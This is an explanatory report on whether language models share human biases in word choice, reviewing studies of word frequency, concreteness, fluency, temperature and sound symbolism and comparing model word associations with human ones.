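# Whether language models share human biases in word choice, and what that does to their text

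## What would it mean for a language model to share a human bias in word choice?

Word choice, which psychologists call lexical selection, is the step in speaking or writing where someone settles on one word out of several that would do. Meaning largely determines the choice, so nobody calls a chair a *table*. But English has many near-synonyms, and meaning does very little to decide between those. A shop can *begin* or *commence* trading in May, and most people would write *begin*. They learned it years before *commence*, they have read and typed it far more often, it is shorter, and it comes to mind sooner.

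A bias in word choice is a consistent preference for some words over others that meaning does not explain. The term does not refer here to prejudice against groups of people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to choose one word among several, and they learned to do so from enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. It would be surprising if they had picked up none of the human biases in it. It is harder than it seems to establish which ones they picked up, and whether those biases work in a model as they do in a person.

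### What sways people

The leading theories of speech production long held that the message alone selects the word. This is hard to test with real words because nobody knows exactly what a speaker meant. Someone who calls a kitten a *cat* may not have had anything more precise in mind. Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022) avoided this problem in *Good-Enough Production* by inventing a vocabulary. Their 181 participants learned eight words, such as *blit* and *pim*, each for a different compass direction, and encountered four of them four times as often as the other four. They then played a game in which they typed a word to send elves digging for treasure. Many directions in the game fell between two learned ones, and the scoring rewarded choosing the closer word much more than answering quickly.

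Players still used the common words for directions that a rarer word fitted better. Across four experiments, the boundary between a common word and a rare neighbour shifted by roughly 3 to 7 degrees, with neighbouring directions 45 degrees apart. Forgetting explains little of this, because in the first three experiments the effect held among players who could name every direction correctly at the end. In the fourth, the effect was not statistically significant in that smaller group.

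People retrieve, recognise and produce common words more readily than rare ones, which is called the **frequency effect**. For instance, they name a picture of a bed faster than a picture of a bell. According to the review *The Word Frequency Effect in Word Processing*, the effect appears at different ranges of frequency in people with different amounts of exposure to language, so the human pattern depends somewhat on which people are studied.

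Word frequency is also correlated with other properties. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* describes the words that speakers retrieve easily as frequent, short and often already mentioned in the conversation. Another property is **age of acquisition**, the age at which people typically learn a word. Adults process early-learned words faster and more accurately, and retain them better after brain damage. A further property is **concreteness**, the degree to which a word names something people can see or touch, which volunteers usually rate from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). *Spoon*, for example, is more concrete than *justice*. In memory experiments, people recall concrete words better than abstract ones.

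**Processing fluency** is how easy something feels to read, say or understand, and people tend to like and believe what feels easy. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, attribute this to a faintly pleasant feeling that comes with low effort, since ease usually signals that something is familiar or predictable. In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) paired foreign names from the same region, one easy for New Zealand students to pronounce and one hard, and asked students to imagine that the names belonged to tour guides. The students rated the guides with easy names as less risky (2.62 against 2.86 on a five-point scale). In another experiment, 105 students judged trivia claims such as "Turtles are deaf", each shown with a name that had no bearing on it. They called 55% of the claims true when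 the name was easy, such as Andrian Babeshko, and slightly fewer, 50%, when it was hard, such as Yevgeny Dherzhinsky.

Readers don't always approve of fluent prose. Winkielman and colleagues point out that a reader may take easy prose as a sign of a skilled writer or of a simple-minded one. People who believe that good things take effort can also come to value difficulty.

Repetition is one of the surest ways to make something easy to process, and it also produces the **mere-exposure effect**, in which people like something more because they have encountered it before. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) reports the classic experiment, in which 72 people saw and pronounced invented seven-letter "Turkish" words up to 25 times each, then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. For all twelve words, people who had seen the word five or more times rated its meaning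 more favorably than people who had seen it twice or less. Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained this result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-style characters that participants only looked at, and found the same effect for all but one character.

The remaining effects concern emotion. **Valence** is how pleasant or unpleasant a word feels (*party* against *death*), and **arousal** is how strongly it stirs the reader (*war* against *pillow*). Psychologists usually measure these effects with the lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and press a key to say whether it is a word. Ferré, Sánchez-Carmona and colleagues (2024), in *How does emotional content influence visual word recognition?*, pooled 23 such studies with 823 participants. People recognised positive words faster than neutral ones, with a modest effect size of 0.30. But journals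 seem to have favoured studies that found the effect, and when the researchers corrected for this, the estimate fell to almost exactly zero.

Even so, very large studies, some covering more than 12,000 English words, keep finding an advantage for positive words. *The role of individual differences in emotional word recognition* reports the same advantage in another large study. It also reports faster responses to high-arousal words, although strong arousal sped up recognition of negative words but not of positive ones. The advantage for positive words is probably real but small. Any comparison between a model and "the human valence effect" needs to specify which human result it uses.

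The evidence is firmer that human vocabulary as a whole leans toward the pleasant. In a study described in *Linguistic Pollyanna Principle* (Dodds, 2023), Dodds and his colleagues took the most common words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, subtitles and song lyrics, and collected about five million ratings of how happy the words are. The ratings leaned positive across the languages, and the lean hardly depended on how common a word was.

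That last finding seems to conflict with an older one. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word they chose was also the more frequent one in a count of printed English from around 1930. The two results may be compatible, since the study of ten languages covered only the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words in each source and did not compare words with their opposites. But because the more favourable word in a pair is usually also the more common, a program that only favoured common words over their opposites would produce cheerful text, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference for happy words.

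For years, psychology experiments seemed to show that negative words slow people down. Ferré and colleagues describe an analysis of the words from 32 of those experiments, which found that the negative words were longer and rarer than the neutral ones and had fewer similarly spelled neighbours. The slowing disappeared once those differences were taken into account.

### How a model picks a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of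 0.4.

Suppose that in the sentence "The shop will … trading in May", the model gives *begin* a probability of 0.6 and *commence* 0.4. A word's **surprisal** is the negative logarithm of its probability, so more predictable words have lower surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, *begin* has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and *commence* has 1.32 bits.

A word's frequency is how often it appears across all text, while its surprisal is how unpredictable it is in a particular context. *Aback* is a rare word, but it is easy to predict after "she was taken". The two can also be distinguished in people. *Lexical frequency and sentence context influence the brain’s response to single words* reports that a word's frequency predicted the magnetic signals from people's brains whatever the sentence context. A study that finds a model favours predictable words does not therefore show that it favours common ones.

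The software can also reshape the probabilities before it draws. The setting that does this is **temperature**, T. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the software then divides the results by their sum so that they again add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so:

- *begin*: 0.6² = 0.36, and 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69
- *commence*: 0.4² = 0.16, and 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.31

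At a temperature of 0.2, the share of *begin* rises to about 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.55. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 1.

Suppose that people who write that sentence also choose *begin* six times in ten. At a temperature of 1, the model matches them exactly. At 0.5, it chooses *begin* more often than they do, although nothing it learned has changed. A researcher who samples at a low temperature and compares the result with human writing will find an exaggerated bias, partly because of the temperature setting.

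### Generating text and judging it

To build a chatbot, developers first train a **base model** to predict text, which only continues whatever text it receives. **Post-training** then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings that compare one answer with another. The part that uses the ratings is called **preference training**. Developers often train a **reward model** on the ratings to score any answer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. A **model judge** is a language model asked to grade a text or pick the better of two.

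A language model can show a bias in the words it generates or in the texts it picks or scores highly as a judge. (In this report, a model "prefers" a text only in the second sense, which implies no feeling of liking.) A finding about one does not automatically apply to the other. Plenty of people write plainly but admire ornate prose, and a chatbot might likewise write *begin* at almost every opportunity yet, as a judge, give the better mark to an essay full of *commence*. Human experiments also test either production or judgment. The treasure hunters in the compass game had to produce words, while the people who rated "Turkish" adjectives or assessed trivia only had to judge what they were shown.

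Training can connect a bias in judgement to a bias in generation. If raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, which researchers call typicality bias, a reward model can learn that preference and preference training can pass it on to the assistant's writing. The two biases are still measured differently. For generation, a researcher can read off the probabilities of *begin* and *commence*, or count the words in many samples. For judgement, the researcher needs pairs of texts that differ in wording but in nothing else that matters, and has to show each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever text comes first.

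### Three different claims

"The model shares a human bias" can mean that the model's text shows the same statistical pattern as human text, that the model responds to an experimental manipulation as people do, or that the bias has the same cause in both. People often confuse these meanings, and evidence for one can leave the others unresolved.

To show that a model and people share a statistical pattern in word choice, researchers need word counts from both. If 70% of the emotional words in a chatbot's letters are pleasant, that figure is uninformative without a count from letters people wrote to the same instructions, because human vocabulary also leans toward pleasant words. The human texts have to match the model's in topic, genre and length, and researchers have to report the model's sampling temperature. Even then, a match is weak evidence of anything deeper, because developers train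 a base model to reproduce the statistics of text, and successful training should produce roughly human word frequencies. A mismatch can be more revealing, for instance when an assistant uses a word much more often than either people or its own base model.

Counting words cannot show which property of a word causes the bias, because common words also tend to be short, learned early and pleasant. A researcher has to change one property and hold the others constant. Zajonc did this by rotating words between groups. One group saw a word 25 times and another saw the same word once or never, so the sound of the word could not explain the result. The same design would work on a model. A researcher could put one invented word into the prompt 25 times and another once, ask the model whether each means something good or bad, and then repeat the test with the words swapped.

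The human baseline should be a group of people doing the same task with the same materials, and the comparison should cover the size of the effect as well as its direction. If a hard-to-pronounce name lowered a model's belief in a claim by forty points, where Newman and colleagues found five in students, the model would share the direction of the human bias but not its size. New materials are safer than famous ones because descriptions of the classic experiments are all over the web, and a model may have learned the published results. Researchers also shouldn't treat 72 runs of one model as 72 participants, since the runs show how much that model's answers vary rather than how much people differ from one another.

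In the most demanding sense, a model shares a human bias only if the bias has the same cause in both. The usual explanations of the human effects involve effort and feeling. Koranda and colleagues describe word choice as a compromise between accuracy and ease of production, and Winkielman and colleagues cite experiments in which easily processed stimuli increased activity in the muscle that people use to smile. For a standard language model, a common token takes about as much computation as a rare one. If the model favours *begin*, the reason may be that *begin* was more frequent in its training text, which is at least similar to human exposure. The model may instead be copying human choices that were shaped by effort, or raters may have rewarded plain words during preference training. All of these would have the same effect on the output, which is partly why researchers disagree over whether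 such preferences are cognitive biases at all.

Telling them apart requires intervening on the model, either by training it on text in which *commence* is the common word or by comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. It also requires agreement on what causes the bias in people, which psychologists do not always have. Some have argued, for example, that how fast people can name a picture depends mainly on the age at which they learned the word, not on the word's frequency.

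## Do models reach for common and concrete words as people do?

Psychologists find out which words come to mind easily by showing someone a word, the cue, and asking for the first word it brings to mind. This task, called word association, suits a comparison with language models because the cue restricts the answer very little. Someone who reads *beach* can answer *sand*, *towel* or *Normandy* without being wrong, so habit can affect the answer more than it affects word choice in the middle of a sentence.

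The largest collection of word associations in English is the Small World of Words, which Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2019. It has 12,282 cue words, with answers from 100 people for each. According to *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025), about 80,000 people took part. Each saw 14 to 18 cues and gave up to three words per cue.

### A hundred people and a hundred runs

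Researchers who want a language model's word associations to compare with people's usually give the model the same cue 100 times and count each run as one person. *What is the Value of Human Word Associations* (2025), an essay from the National University of Singapore, attributes the method's appeal to model answers taking a fraction of the time and money and matching human data well in several fields. It also questions the practice, with good reason, since all 100 runs draw on one model's probabilities.

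In principle, if 47% of people answer *sand*, a base model that predicted their answers perfectly would give *sand* a probability of 0.47, and 100 draws from it would look much like answers from 100 people. But the association studies described here mostly used assistants, whose probabilities have been changed by post-training. The studies also did not always sample at a temperature of 1.

Asking a model to play different people does not obviously make its answers more varied. Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms*, gave the small model Mistral-7B every cue 100 times, first alone and then with the age, gender and other details of the original participants. Across all cues, people produced 134,217 different answers. Mistral produced 43,993 without those details and 32,792 with them, partly because it more often failed to answer.

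### Common words

The closest test of word frequency is *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026). The researchers gave each of 490 cues from the Small World of Words 100 times to three assistants, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, so Qwen is by far the largest, though all three are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The models gave three words each time, as people had, but the researchers analysed only the first.

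For each pair of cue and answer, they looked up how often both words occur in Wikipedia and calculated log₂(frequency of answer ÷ frequency of cue). A score of 0 means that the two words are equally common, 1 means that the answer is twice as common as the cue, and −1 means that it is half as common. At a temperature of 1, the results were:

| Source of answers | Mean score | Answer's frequency relative to the cue | Middle half of scores |
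|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.00 | 1.0 times | −2.3 to 3.6 |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 1.6 times | −1.4 to 3.7 |
| Llama | 1.37 | 2.6 times | −0.8 to 3.9 |
| Qwen | 2.22 | 4.7 times | 0.2 to 4.3 |

On average, Qwen's answers were about 4.7 times as common as the cues, while people's were no more common than the cues. Much of this gap, which makes the models seem to exaggerate a human bias, may come from the way the researchers counted. They entered each different pair only once, however many people gave it, so *sand*, which 47% of people gave for *beach*, counts as much as an answer only one person gave. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers per cue and Qwen gave 1.4, so the human average includes many rare answers, while Qwen's consists almost entirely of the answers it gave most often. Weighting each answer by the number of people who gave it would be fairer, and would probably bring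 the human average closer to the models'.

The last column of the table shows the same pattern. The ranges have fairly similar upper ends but very different lower ends. In a quarter of the human pairs, the answer was at least five times rarer than its cue, while in three quarters of Qwen's pairs, the answer was more common than the cue. The models differ from people mainly in giving fewer rare answers. The researchers also assigned a frequency of 1 to anything missing from their Wikipedia word list, which may have lowered the human average further, since people sometimes type whole phrases.

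Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models mirror the human pattern, noting that the source of an answer (people or one of the three models) accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the scores (η² = 0.009). But that figure understates how unusual Qwen is. Of the roughly 30,000 pairs in the analysis, about 19,000 came from people and about 700 from Qwen, so even a large difference in Qwen's answers could hardly raise that percentage.

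People and models both tended to give answers more common than the cue for about three quarters of the cues, from rare to moderately common, and answers rarer than the cue for the most common ones. The pattern was strongest in people and weakest in Llama and Qwen. But arithmetic nearly guarantees it, because an answer's frequency barely depends on its cue's frequency (the correlation is 0.16), and almost any answer to a very rare word will be more common than that word. A program that picked answers at random from everyday vocabulary would produce a similar pattern.

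Temperature had little effect on the models' tendency to choose common words. They chose slightly rarer words as the temperature rose, but temperature explained only 0.7% to 3.5% of the variation within each model.

### Concrete words

Rodriguez and colleagues divided the concreteness rating of each answer by that of its cue, using published ratings of about 40,000 words. The ratio averaged 1.14 for people, 1.12 for Mistral, 1.18 for Llama and 1.05 for Qwen, so answers from people and all three models were on average slightly more concrete than the cues. The source of the answer explained only 0.3% of the variation, and temperature had almost no effect.

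Concrete cues tended to draw concrete answers, with a correlation of 0.50, and abstract cues tended to draw answers more concrete than themselves, as when someone answers *justice* with *judge*. The scale explains part of this, because an answer can be much more concrete than a cue rated 1.5 but only slightly more concrete than one rated 4.9. People moved further toward the concrete than models did when the cue was abstract, whereas the models' answers were relatively more concrete than people's when the cue was already concrete. Perhaps people draw on things they have seen and handled, which a model cannot do, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

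Rodriguez and colleagues measured how concrete the answers are, while the 2024 study of Mistral by Abramski and colleagues counted how many different answers each cue draws. People give fewer different answers to concrete cues than to abstract ones, and each answer is more common. Abramski and colleagues found no sign of this in Mistral's answers without profiles and only a very faint one with them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the broad agreement above, because a model could answer *justice* with *judge*, as people do, and still give as many different answers to *spoon* as to *justice*. The finding also comes from plots of a single small model, and Xiao and colleagues, who tested larger models, did not examine concreteness.

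### Typical answers and varied answers

For *beach*, people gave 30 different answers, while Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4 and Qwen gave 1. Qwen answered *sand* in all 100 of its runs, Mistral in 49 and Llama in 31.

Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how typical the models' answers were of people's. For each answer, they took the share of people who gave it, subtracted the average share across all the different human answers to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation of those shares. Suppose 60% of people give one answer to a cue and four other answers get 10% each. The average share is 20% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the popular answer scores (60 − 20) / 20 = 2 and each of the others scores −0.5. People's answers therefore average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1. A model that always gives the popular answer scores 2, twice the human average.

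The experiment produced a similar result. Each cell in the table below gives the average number of different answers per cue, followed by the average typicality score. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers per cue, with an average typicality score of 1.67.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.9 / 1.62 | 14.5 / 1.50 | 24.6 / 0.97 | 33.8 / 0.63 |
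| Llama | 1.5 / 2.07 | 6.8 / 1.81 | 16.5 / 1.41 | 27.5 / 1.00 |
| Qwen | 1.1 / 2.60 | 1.4 / 2.56 | 1.8 / 2.52 | 2.6 / 2.47 |

No setting matched people on both variety and typicality. Raising the temperature made Mistral and Llama more varied, but the added answers were ones that people rarely or never give. At a temperature of 2, Mistral produced 9,749 different words over the 490 cues, compared with 9,175 for people, but its typicality was well under half the human figure. Qwen hardly changed, because it gives its first choice such a high probability that the alternatives remain unlikely even at a temperature of 2. A single measure can be misleading. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral's typicality was almost exactly human, but it gave fewer than three different answers per cue.

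Whether Qwen's answers are human-like depends on what they are supposed to represent. They are often very good guesses at the most popular answer, although for some cues Qwen gives an answer that few people give. They are very poor as a sample of 100 people. They don't resemble one person's answers either, since more than half of people did not say *sand*, and anyone who gave the most popular answer to cue after cue would be very unusual. Rodriguez and colleagues call the prototypical speaker an abstraction that no individual embodies.

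Newer models are narrow in a similar way. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." *Oak* made up 95% of the answers. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human answers, the models' answers as a group were more concentrated than people's. This narrowing resembles mode collapse, and it makes word preferences harder to measure, because we can learn very little about how a model ranks other words if it always gives the same one.

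### Where the association studies disagree

*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set of model answers, from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering nearly the whole Small World of Words. After cleaning, people had given 116,640 different answers, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. Llama looks almost as varied as people here and far more varied than Mistral, but Rodriguez and colleagues found Llama less varied than Mistral at every temperature they tried.

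The temperature used for the larger set was not reported, and trial runs by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it was probably not 1. The count also pools answers across all cues and includes nonsense such as *printassociatedwordsinputword*. Llama's varied answers also differed from people's. When Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its answers and compared the links among words that both Llama and people had used, 81% of Llama's links were absent from the human set.

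Their prompt contained a worked example in which the input *sea* leads to *water*, *beach* and *sun*. These are all common, concrete nouns, so the example may have encouraged the models to produce similar words. Rodriguez and colleagues used the same procedure, so it is unclear how much of the models' tendency toward common words came from the prompt.

Xiao and colleagues gave no such example. They ran GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B through more than a million trials each, each time telling the model to be a person with the age, gender, education and dialect of a real participant. The models' answers were still far less varied than people's. Entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the possibilities, was 2.86 bits lower for GPT-4o than for people and 2.91 bits lower for Llama. Each bit of lost entropy halves the equivalent number of equally likely answers, so people spread theirs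 over about seven times as many. Llama ran at a temperature of 0.6, which would have narrowed its answers somewhat, but GPT-4o ran at 1.

The most frequent answers from these larger models also differed in part from people's. Xiao and colleagues counted how often each word appeared as an answer across all cues. GPT-4o shared 54 of its 100 most frequent answers with people, and Llama shared 43. *Water* and *money* ranked high for both people and models, but *sex* was more prominent among people's answers and *computer* among the models'. The researchers suggest that developers' restrictions on vulgar content may explain some of the difference.

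The two groups of researchers also seem to disagree about whether model answers can predict how fast people recognise words. In the LLM World of Words, model answers predicted this about as well as human answers did. Abramski and colleagues used 50 target words, such as *nurse*, which people had seen just after either a related word (*doctor*) or an unrelated one (*doctrine*). They simulated how activation would spread from word to word through each network of answers. The correlation between activation and people's reaction times was −0.63 for the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 for the models. Xiao and colleagues instead tested recognition speed for about 12,000 individual words. How often people gave a word as an answer correlated with recognition speed at 0.54, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.33 for Llama's.

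These results are compatible because the first test depends on which words go together, while the second depends on which words are prominent overall. The models do well on the first and match people less well on the second. In a test related to the first, similarity scores from GPT-4o's network agreed with people's ratings as closely as scores from the human network did.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the models mainly capture simple statistics such as word frequency. Their figures support this only in part, because frequency accounts for about half of the correlation in both GPT-4o and people. When they controlled for frequency, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.18 for GPT-4o and from 0.54 to 0.27 for people.

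### What rare words do to a model

Researchers can also look for a frequency effect by putting rare words into a text and seeing how a model responds. White and Arase (2026) did this in *FreqBLiMP*, using a standard grammar test with 67 kinds of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

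White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs of each kind in three versions, with common, rare and very rare words. The median word in the common version occurs about once in 90,000 words of English, compared with about once in 14 million in the very rare version. They tested seven base models. From the common version to the very rare one, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, which with natural logarithms means each word became about 13 times less probable. Accuracy on the grammar test fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, from starting scores between 76% and 79%.

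Rare words reduced accuracy most where the grammar depends on knowing a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because *flounce* doesn't take an object. When White and Arase asked models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 15 points with very rare words. Accuracy on agreement between words, as in *this book*, held up well and sometimes improved.

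Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs and had trouble with the same kinds of sentences as the models. On those where the models' performance had mostly declined, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and they answered "cannot decide" twice as often. On those where the models had been stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%.

Training to predict text should produce this fall in probability, and the fall does not show that models pick a common word over a better one. Both sentences in a pair contain words of similar rarity, so the model never has to choose between a common word that fits badly and a rare word that fits well. The treasure hunters in the experiment by Koranda and colleagues did have to make that choice.

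*FreqBLiMP* also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring an assistant's word preferences from its probabilities. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities, the base version of Gemma-4-31B was right on 77% of pairs and the assistant version on only 59%. But the assistant version reached 88% when they asked it directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Post-training had made the raw probability of a bare sentence a much poorer guide to what the model could do.

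Common wording also seems to help models follow instructions. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) propose a "textual frequency law", which holds that among prompts with the same meaning, the one with the most common words works best. They score a sentence by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies, which is the nth root of the product of the frequencies for n words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 paraphrases of each test question, ten in common words and ten in rare ones. The researchers kept the highest- and lowest-scoring versions only if three annotators agreed that the meaning had not changed.

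On school mathematics problems, versions with common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions, the gains were about two points. Common wording also improved DeepSeek-V3's translations from English on a standard measure for 99 of 100 languages.

"Law" is a strong word for this, because the rarer versions of the mathematics problems also had more complicated sentences and were harder to read by a standard formula. For translation, the researchers compared 144 pairs with equally deep sentence structure and still found a clear advantage for common words. But they measured overlap with a reference translation of the original sentence, so a faithful translation of an oddly worded paraphrase may score lower because it keeps the odd wording. The evidence that common wording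 makes better training data is weaker. Without a special ordering of the examples, fine-tuning on common paraphrases beat fine-tuning on rare ones in only two of four languages on the same measure. Lu and colleagues have good evidence that the wording of a prompt matters, which resembles the human advantage in processing common words, but they did not test which words a model chooses.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested how nine models translated a word when the prompt gave it a new definition that conflicted with its familiar one. The models used the new meaning 79% of the time when the word was rare and 71% when it was common, perhaps because the meanings of common words are harder to override. The estimated frequency of the word they had to write in the other language made no significant difference.

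### Common words against rare synonyms

None of these experiments makes a model choose between synonyms such as *begin* and *commence*. No published study appears to give models sentences in which a common word and a rare synonym fit equally well, measure how often they choose each, and compare their choices with people's in the same sentences. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which models choose freely among words with different meanings, and word frequency matters less in those tests than one might expect.

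In a small technical report, *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, mostly opposites such as *sweet* and *bitter*, and gave each pair in both orders. The models favored the more common word in 19 of 30 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. They chose *mellow* over *sharp* 70% of the time, although *sharp* is about 14 times as common. Position mattered more, since models picked the first word in about two thirds of trials without added context.

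Parikh's much larger census tested word frequency directly. The models' favourite answer was also the word most common in general use, among the answers they gave, in only 14 of its 96 categories. *Potato* is a more common word than *carrot*, but when models had to name a vegetable, *carrot* made up 92% of the answers and *potato* made up 4 of 828. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of answers were *serendipity*, which ranks 113th in general use among the 122 different answers.

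Within categories, the models tended to give more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But they picked their favourite word 63% of the time, while a program choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would have picked it only 12% of the time on average. Parikh concludes that frequency helps to determine which words are available, but something else determines which one the models favour. They may favour typical examples of a category, which would fit *carrot* and *oak* but hardly explains *serendipity*.

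In running text, models can even move away from plain words. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), passages revised by models used longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary than the human originals. A model that always answers *beach* with *sand* may still change *begin* to *commence* when asked to improve a paragraph.

A direct test would not be difficult to build. *Back to the Future* (2025) reports that when people produce one word in place of another, the substitute is more likely to be frequent and predictable from the preceding context. To look for the same pattern in models, researchers could give people and models the same sentences with a gap and a pair of synonyms, match the synonyms for length, and vary the context so that sometimes the rarer word fits better. They could also adapt the treasure game by teaching a model the game's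 invented words in a prompt. This would remove any influence of word frequency in the training text, but the game would then measure the effect of having just read a word several times, which may work quite differently in a model from years of exposure in a person.

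## Do a word's sound, its length and recent use sway models as they sway people?

Someone naming a character or finishing a sentence may favour a word because it sounds right, because it is short, or because they have just read it. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested whether the same things sway chatbots. They took twelve experiments from the psychology of language, registered their methods in advance, and ran each item 1,000 times on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten of the twelve and Vicuna in seven.

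Both models are long out of date. The ChatGPT versions are from December 2022 to February 2023, so the results are history, but later researchers reused many of the experiments. Six of them concern single words:

| What the researchers counted | Conditions compared | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" as the meaning of an invented word | Round-sounding / spiky-sounding word | 79% / 49% | 38% / 32% |
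| *She* or *her* for an invented name | Name ends in a vowel / a consonant | 71% / 25% | 40% / 2% |
| Choice of a short form, such as *math* | Predictable / unpredictable meaning | 26% / 20% | 31% / 31% |
| Answers that fit one meaning of an ambiguous word | Meaning recently read / not read | 53% / 33% | 32% / 15% |
| American meaning of a word such as *bonnet* | American / British user | 46% / 36% | 62% / 33% |
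| American word, such as *apartment* | American / British user | 93% / 91% | 88% / 65% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the two for short forms. But a score of ten out of twelve doesn't reflect the size of the effects. In the last row's experiment, the simulated user claimed to be a student from New York or London, then gave definitions such as "a housing unit common in big cities". People doing a similar task use more American words for a speaker with an American accent. Both models' results count as successes, although Vicuna adjusted its words to the user considerably and ChatGPT gave the American word almost every time, whichever city the user claimed to be from.

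ChatGPT answered many items in one conversation, as a person would in a laboratory, while Vicuna answered one item per conversation. This may explain some of the differences between their results.

### Round and spiky words

Most people match the invented word *bouba* to a rounded shape and *kiki* to a spiky one. Psychologists call such links between speech sounds and other qualities **sound symbolism**. Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Vicuna ten invented words that people find round-sounding, such as *maluma*, and ten they find spiky-sounding, such as *takete*. Word by word, ChatGPT's answers correlated with people's at 0.85. Vicuna's correlation of 0.18 was too weak to distinguish from chance.

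A text model has no access to sound, but spelling records a good deal about it. The researchers suggest that tokens could carry the association between sound and shape. GPT-3.5 splits *kiki* into *k* and *iki*, and if *k* appears more often near descriptions of spiky things than of round ones, the model can learn the link from text alone. The result for names has a simpler explanation. English women's names end in vowels more often than men's do, and a model can learn that pattern from spelling, which is enough for it to call *Pelcra* "she" and *Pelcrad* "he".

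Tokens may be a reasonable substitute for sounds. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (2025), found that tokens often match units that people use, even though a compression algorithm picks them with no regard for meaning or pronunciation. Across 17 languages, people recognised a word faster after reading another with the same final token, as with French *morphine* after *aspirine*, which both end in *ine*. Other shared endings helped less.

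Word association shows a similar effect. People who can't think of a related word sometimes give a similar-sounding one, such as *urinal* for *diurnal*. Cue words with few neighbours in meaning tended to share more letters with their answers, but only where those letters formed a token. This was true of both people's answers and the Llama, Mistral and Claude answers in the LLM World of Words, though the relationship was weak in both. Shared tokens can also mislead a model. GPT-4o tended to rate words that shared a token as related even when a separate measure of meaning put them far apart.

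Later tests of sound symbolism have produced mixed results. In a bachelor's thesis, *Magnitude symbolism without sound*, Kowalczyk (2026) asked three models to rate the size of what each of 40 invented words described. People generally rate words with *i* as smaller and words with *a* or *o* as larger. GPT-4o-mini reproduced this pattern almost completely, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced part of it. Qwen3.5-9B's only significant effect was the opposite of the human one. The results also changed with the rating scale and with whether the words appeared in ordinary spelling or phonetic symbols.

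*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,930 newly invented words, using scales such as sharp–round and big–small. The "correct" answers came from earlier human ratings of the sounds. The models' average score beat a baseline of 0.50 on 13 of 19 scales, whereas guessing would probably have done so on nine or ten. The overall result is modest, though the models did well on sharp–round, the best-known scale.

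Even models that process recorded speech, and so have access to the sound itself, match people's judgments only partly at best. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 536 invented words to eight such models and asked how rounded and how pointed each one sounded. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, against a maximum of 0.84 allowed by the human ratings. Three models showed no significant correlation.

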